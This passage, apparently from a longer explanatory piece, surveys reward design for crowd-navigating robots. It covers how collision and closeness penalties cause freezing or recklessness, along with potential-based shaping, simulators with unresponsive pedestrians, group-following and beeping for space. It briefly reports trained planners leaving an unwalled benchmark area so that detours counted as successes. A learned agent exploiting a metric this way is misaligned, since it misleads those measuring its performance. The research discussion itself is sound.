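The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists the usual parts of the reward: arrival, progress, collisions, uncomfortable closeness and sometimes time. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives a typical set of values, where d is the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest person.

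| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 |
| Hitting a person | −0.5 |
| Hitting an obstacle | −0.05 |
| Being within 0.2 m of a person | −(0.2 − d)/8 for each quarter of a second |

The robot also earns a little for progress toward the goal and loses a little for turning fast.

### When waiting scores best

Suppose a robot can either cross a crowd or wait at the edge, where nobody comes near it. If crossing leads to a collision with probability p, and the collision penalty is C, crossing scores on average

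(1 − p) − C·p

Waiting scores zero, so it is the robot's best choice once C exceeds (1 − p)/p. This is the paralysis condition, where the task reward is 1 − p, the impact is p and the penalty weight is C.

Either failure can make the robot wait when it should cross. Suppose C is 4 and the real risk is 10%, because people make room. Crossing is then worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the robot should go. A robot that has only met people who never step aside might have learned to expect a risk of 30%. It would value crossing at 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 and wait, which is the crowd planner's mistake. A robot that correctly estimated the risk at 10% would also wait if C were 10, because crossing would be worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The cause in that case, as with the crate-world agent, is the size of the penalty.

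Typical collision penalties are far below these levels. With C at 0.5, crossing is better than waiting as long as the risk of a collision is below 67%. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) uses a penalty of 0.25, which raises that threshold to 80% with the same reward of 1 for arriving. A robot trained this way is more likely to be reckless than to freeze, unless something else discourages it from taking risks.

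Closeness penalties can make waiting the robot's best choice if they add up over neighbours. Suppose crossing takes the robot within 0.1 m of people for five seconds. By the formula in the table, it loses 0.0125 points per step for 20 steps, or 0.25 in all, which leaves 0.75 of the reward for arriving. The formula counts only the nearest person, so the loss is the same in a denser crowd. If the designer instead added up the penalties for everyone within range, four people at that distance would cancel the whole reward. Five would make crossing worth −0.25, so the robot would do best to wait even if it expected no collisions.

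Designers often try to prevent freezing by penalizing delay. In the reward that Malmir and colleagues used, the robot gains 50 points for arriving and loses 50 for either colliding or running out of time. Waiting until the end is then as bad as hitting somebody, so trying to cross is worthwhile even if the chance of success is slim. They think this probably helps explain why their robot rarely timed out but often collided.

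*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) describes a more selective reward. The robot receives a small penalty at every time step, but earns a reward for stopping when somebody is in its way. The penalty for a contact is heaviest if the robot was moving and the person was in front of it. Other contacts bring a smaller penalty, because the robot isn't entirely to blame. A stationary robot is therefore still penalized when somebody bumps into it, whereas under passive safety it would not be at fault.

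### Raising the penalty until the robots stop

The most direct way to test whether crowd robots can fail like impact-penalized agents is to raise the collision penalty and see whether the robots stop. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2022) varied the penalty in simulated crowds for computer graphics, where every member was a learning agent. The standard reward gave an agent 10 points for reaching its goal and subtracted 0.05 for each time step in contact with another agent. In a scene with 12 agents crossing a circle, a penalty of about 0.05 worked best, and agents reached their goals less reliably when it was much higher or lower.

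They then raised the penalty to as much as 20, 400 times the standard value, in a scene where 50 agents crossed at the intersection of two corridors. The success rate fell, and most agents stayed where they were. The standard reward also subtracts about 1 point for each time step an agent stands still, so a penalty for idling may not prevent paralysis if the collision penalty is heavy enough. With other design choices, one group often walked to its destination while the other never moved.

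The agents that stood still used the least energy, which made them look efficient. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had also considered using energy itself as the penalty, with no reward for arriving. Their formula gives about 27 joules per kilogram of body mass for walking 8 m at a normal pace, and about 37 for standing until the time limit. But they discounted later energy use by 1% per time step, which reduces the totals to about 19 and 16, so standing still scores best even on an empty floor.

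A heavier collision penalty doesn't always make a robot freeze. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained robots to steer past fixed pillars. Multiplying the collision penalty by 50 cut collisions from 6.5% to 1.0% in the training conditions, and the robots also succeeded more often with some pillar sizes they hadn't trained on. Pillars leave a clear route, so a robot can avoid the penalty by steering better, but in a dense crowd the only sure way to avoid it may be not to enter.

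Designers can also make a robot cautious by changing how it weighs bad outcomes. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) compared this with a heavier collision penalty in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*. Doubling the penalty left the number of collisions unchanged with one sensor setup and cut it by about a third with another. The team also trained robots to maximize their average result over only the worst outcomes, and tested them on a 54 m course through an office. A robot that considered the worst 25% of outcomes took 141 seconds in one direction and 128 in the other, while one that considered the worst 75% took 104 and 114, and neither hit anything. The slower robot was over-conservative but still finished the course. A robot trained by a different method with the same 25% setting took only 107 and 114 seconds. Each of these times comes from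 a single run.

A hard limit on closeness has a similar drawback. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) limited how much the robot could intrude over a whole run into areas where people were or might soon be. Training adjusted the penalty weight until the robot met the limit. Compared with a similar robot without the limit, collisions fell from 5.9% to 2.9%, and the average time to the goal rose from 13.4 to 17.5 seconds. Only 0.13% of runs timed out. *SoNIC* (2024), which describes a similar method, recommends setting the limit as low as possible while still letting training converge.

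Malmir and colleagues tested strictness differently, by adding a stop rule to a robot that had already learned to navigate. The rule halted the robot whenever the estimated time until contact with a person fell below a set limit. The table gives the results with ten pedestrians.

| Stop if contact is closer than | Success | Collisions with pedestrians | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |
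| 0.5 s | 79.8% | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| 1.0 s | 76.0% | 19.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 s | 68.0% | 25.2% | 4.1% |
| 2.0 s | 52.9% | 30.9% | 14.0% |

The strictest rule made the robot time out 35 times as often. It also nearly doubled the robot's collisions, because simulated pedestrians walked into it after it stopped. They could steer around the robot but never slowed down for it, so real people would probably have hit it less often. The results still show how a stricter rule can cause both paralysis and harm if stopping isn't safe.

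Robots sometimes stand still for reasons other than caution. Malmir and colleagues trained eight more robots to test one of their design choices. Six of them stood still when no pedestrians were in the room but moved normally when one or more were present. Avoiding pedestrians can't explain this, and researchers who counted only timeouts could mistake such a training fault for over-caution.

### Shrinking the penalty as the crowd thickens

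In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal address the problem of closeness penalties that add up. They argue that large collision penalties can encourage freezing, and they wanted to guide the robot with a gentler signal that wouldn't grow too large in a dense crowd.

The simulated arena measured 3 m by 3 m. The robot trained with 11 to 16 pedestrians, or 1.2 to 1.8 per square metre, and was then tested with up to 21, or 2.3 per square metre. The robot and the pedestrians started at random positions, and the robot had 100 time steps to reach a random goal. The table shows how often it arrived without touching anybody in 500 runs at each crowd size.

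| Planner | 11 pedestrians | 15 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their method | 96.2% | 94.8% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| LSTM-RL (learned) | 91.2% | 85.8% | 80.8% | 74.8% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| Social force model | 42.6% | 40.6% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| DS-RNN (learned) | 43.6% | 36.2% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| SARL (learned) | 47.0% | 34.0% | 16.6% | 9.8% |

In the densest crowd, the new method beat SARL and DS-RNN by more than 70 points, but beat LSTM-RL, which received the same information about its nearest neighbours, by only about 12. Unlike the learned planners, ORCA and the social force model, which steers the robot as if people repelled it, were given everyone's exact position and speed.

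The researchers also measured the freezing rate, the share of time steps in which the robot moved below a low speed threshold. Their method's rate stayed below 1% at every density, while ORCA's rose as the crowd grew.

The closeness penalty is a sum over everyone near the robot. The researchers multiply it by a factor, η, that shrinks as the number of people nearby rises. They then combine it with the distance to the goal in a score, Φ, for the robot's current situation:

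Φ = −(weighted distance to goal) − η·(weighted closeness penalties)

Potential-based shaping gives the robot a reward of γ·Φ(next) − Φ(now) at each step, where Φ is the score of a state and γ is the discount factor. This rewards changes in the score rather than the score itself.

This difference matters for paralysis. Suppose the robot moves close to a group, which raises its closeness penalty by 3 points, stays there for 20 steps and then moves away. With an ordinary penalty, it loses 3 points per step, or 60 in total. With shaping and γ close to 1, it loses 3 points when it approaches, loses almost nothing while it stays, and regains the 3 points when it leaves. The stepwise baseline similarly penalizes the agent only once for rescuing the vase.

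In theory, even unscaled closeness penalties would hardly change which policy is best, because they nearly cancel out over a run. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal don't claim a formal guarantee of this, since their robot sees only part of its surroundings. They describe the shaping as a learning aid.

With 21 pedestrians, the robot succeeded in 86.4% of runs with scaling, 80.4% without it, and 79.6% with the whole shaping term removed. The 6-point gain from scaling is smaller than the standard deviation of the unscaled results across random seeds, which was 7.4 points. In crowds of the sizes used for training, the three versions performed about equally well.

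The ablation also leaves the cause of the gain unclear. The researchers didn't report freezing rates for each version, so the unscaled robot may have failed by stopping or by hitting people. Because they kept the collision penalty the same throughout, the experiment also can't show whether a heavy collision penalty causes freezing, or whether scaling the closeness penalty would prevent it.

Changing how the robot received information about the crowd had a much larger effect than changing the reward. The neural network normally received details of only a fixed number of the nearest pedestrians. Without that limit, success with 21 pedestrians fell from 86.4% to 2.0%, because the extra people filled inputs that had always been empty during training.

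Dividing AUP's penalty by SCALE stops it from growing just because the designer has added more auxiliary goals, much as η stops the robot's penalty from growing just because more people are nearby. But auxiliary goals are only a way of measuring the agent's impact, so averaging over more of them doesn't ignore anybody, whereas each extra neighbour is another person the robot could bother. If η halves when the number of neighbours doubles, each person counts for less, and the robot can come equally close to twice as many people for the same penalty. This may be reasonable where everybody has to stand close together.

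Neither kind of scaling removes the trade-off. AUP's scaling doesn't prevent paralysis when λ is too high, and a robot with scaled closeness penalties could still stall if its collision penalty were high enough.

### Simulated people who never make room

The simulator affects what a robot learns to expect from people. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018), which introduced SARL, describes a visible setting, in which simulated people avoid both the robot and one another, and an invisible setting, in which they avoid only one another. The invisible setting lets researchers test how well the robot avoids people without their help.

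Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, describe a widely used benchmark, CrowdNav++, in which 20 people walk around a 12 m by 12 m area and never react to the robot. They point out that this prevents the robot from succeeding by driving aggressively and forcing everybody out of the way. But a robot trained there also can't learn that people make room, so it learns from experience much the same assumption that is written into predict-then-plan software.

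Some robots went around the crowd by leaving the test area, which has no walls in the benchmark. Li and Garcke found that the trained CrowdNav++ planner did this in 16% of its successful runs, compared with 32% for ORCA. Because these detours counted as successes, Li and Garcke added walls and counted touching them as a collision.

Training only with cooperative people can make a robot dangerous because it can learn to rely on them to avoid collisions. In *COLSON* (2025), ORCA, a planner that assumes people will help avoid collisions, succeeded in 90.8% of runs when people could see the robot and 19.0% when they couldn't. A learned planner's success rate fell from 86.9% to 41.7% in the same tests.

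Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, tried to combine the benefits of both kinds of training. They first trained a cautious robot among people who never reacted to it, then froze its neural network and trained a small add-on among people who did. As the robot moves, a separate network estimates from each person's recent movements whether they are responding to it. If the people nearby and ahead seem responsive, the robot relies more on the add-on.

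In simulated crowds of 20, averaged over five mixes of responsive and unresponsive people, this robot's paths were 16.7% shorter than the cautious robot's. It also succeeded 14.9 percentage points more often than a robot trained only among responsive people. The estimates were correct about 85% of the time in simulation. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, their balanced accuracy was 73%. This measure gives equal weight to people who avoided the robot and people who didn't.

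Santjoko and colleagues also explain why uncertainty can mislead a cautious robot. When someone steps aside for the robot, its forecast of that person's movement turns out to be wrong. A planner that widens its safety margins after every wrong forecast will therefore become more cautious just as a path opens.

The agents trained by Kwiatkowski and colleagues stopped when the researchers changed the penalty. Santjoko's robot took shorter paths because of what it had learned about people, although both stages of training had the same objective. Robots that learn from penalties can therefore become over-cautious because of the penalty or because of what they learn about people. None of the experiments described here varied both the penalty and people's responsiveness while counting timeouts, so it is unclear how much each contributes in a typical robot.

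### Following people and asking them to move

*HiCrowd* avoids part of the problem by giving the robot somebody to follow. Its learned component picks a point for the robot to head toward, and a conventional planner steers there while keeping away from people. The reward for the learned component has no collision or closeness penalty. *HiCrowd* instead gives it reward for reaching the goal, for progress, and for moving with a nearby group:

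follow reward = speed match × direction match × nearness

Each factor is at most 1, and only the best-matching group counts. The direction match falls to 0.37 for a group whose heading differs from the robot's by 15°, and to 0.02 at 30°. The robot therefore gains almost nothing from a group coming toward it, and in the three-person corridor it would have nobody to follow.

In tests with recorded pedestrians, who couldn't react to the robot, HiCrowd never timed out and hit somebody in 12% of runs. The conventional planner on its own, heading straight for the goal, timed out in 15% and hit somebody in 9%. It also stood still for 5.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for HiCrowd. Following a group nearly eliminated freezing but slightly increased collisions. SARL, which learned from collision penalties, hit somebody in 71% of runs and timed out in only 5%, which fits the calculation that typical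 penalties make robots reckless.

The follow reward mainly sped up training. Without it, the robot still learned to follow people eventually, because that was a good way to reach the goal.

The researchers also ran 20 trials in a busy science museum, where the robot often had to get around about ten people. They saw no collisions or freezing, even when the robot moved against the flow of visitors. For safety, the robot drove only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have been making room for the supervisor.

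Another option is to let the robot ask for space. *L2B* (Nishimura and Yonetani, 2020) added a beep to SARL's possible actions. Anyone in front of the robot and less than 1 m away moved aside when it beeped. To discourage overuse, the robot lost 0.2 × (1 − d) points for beeping at somebody d metres away. The penalty for a beep at 0.4 m was therefore 0.12 points, about half the penalty for a collision. Like the courtesy term for a car, this term penalizes the robot for imposing on people.

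| Pedestrians | Timeouts, SARL | Timeouts, with beep | Collisions, SARL | Collisions, with beep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| 15 | 15.8% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 11.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 9.4% |

The beep almost eliminated timeouts, but it roughly doubled collisions when there were 10 or 15 pedestrians. These pedestrians always obeyed the beep, and real ones might ignore or resent the robot.

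Nishimura and Yonetani also varied the beep penalty from half to double its usual size. With 15 pedestrians, a lower penalty led to more successful runs because frequent beeping opened shorter paths. With 20 pedestrians, a lower penalty led to fewer successful runs. Nishimura and Yonetani suggest that the people the robot beeped at had too little room to move away.
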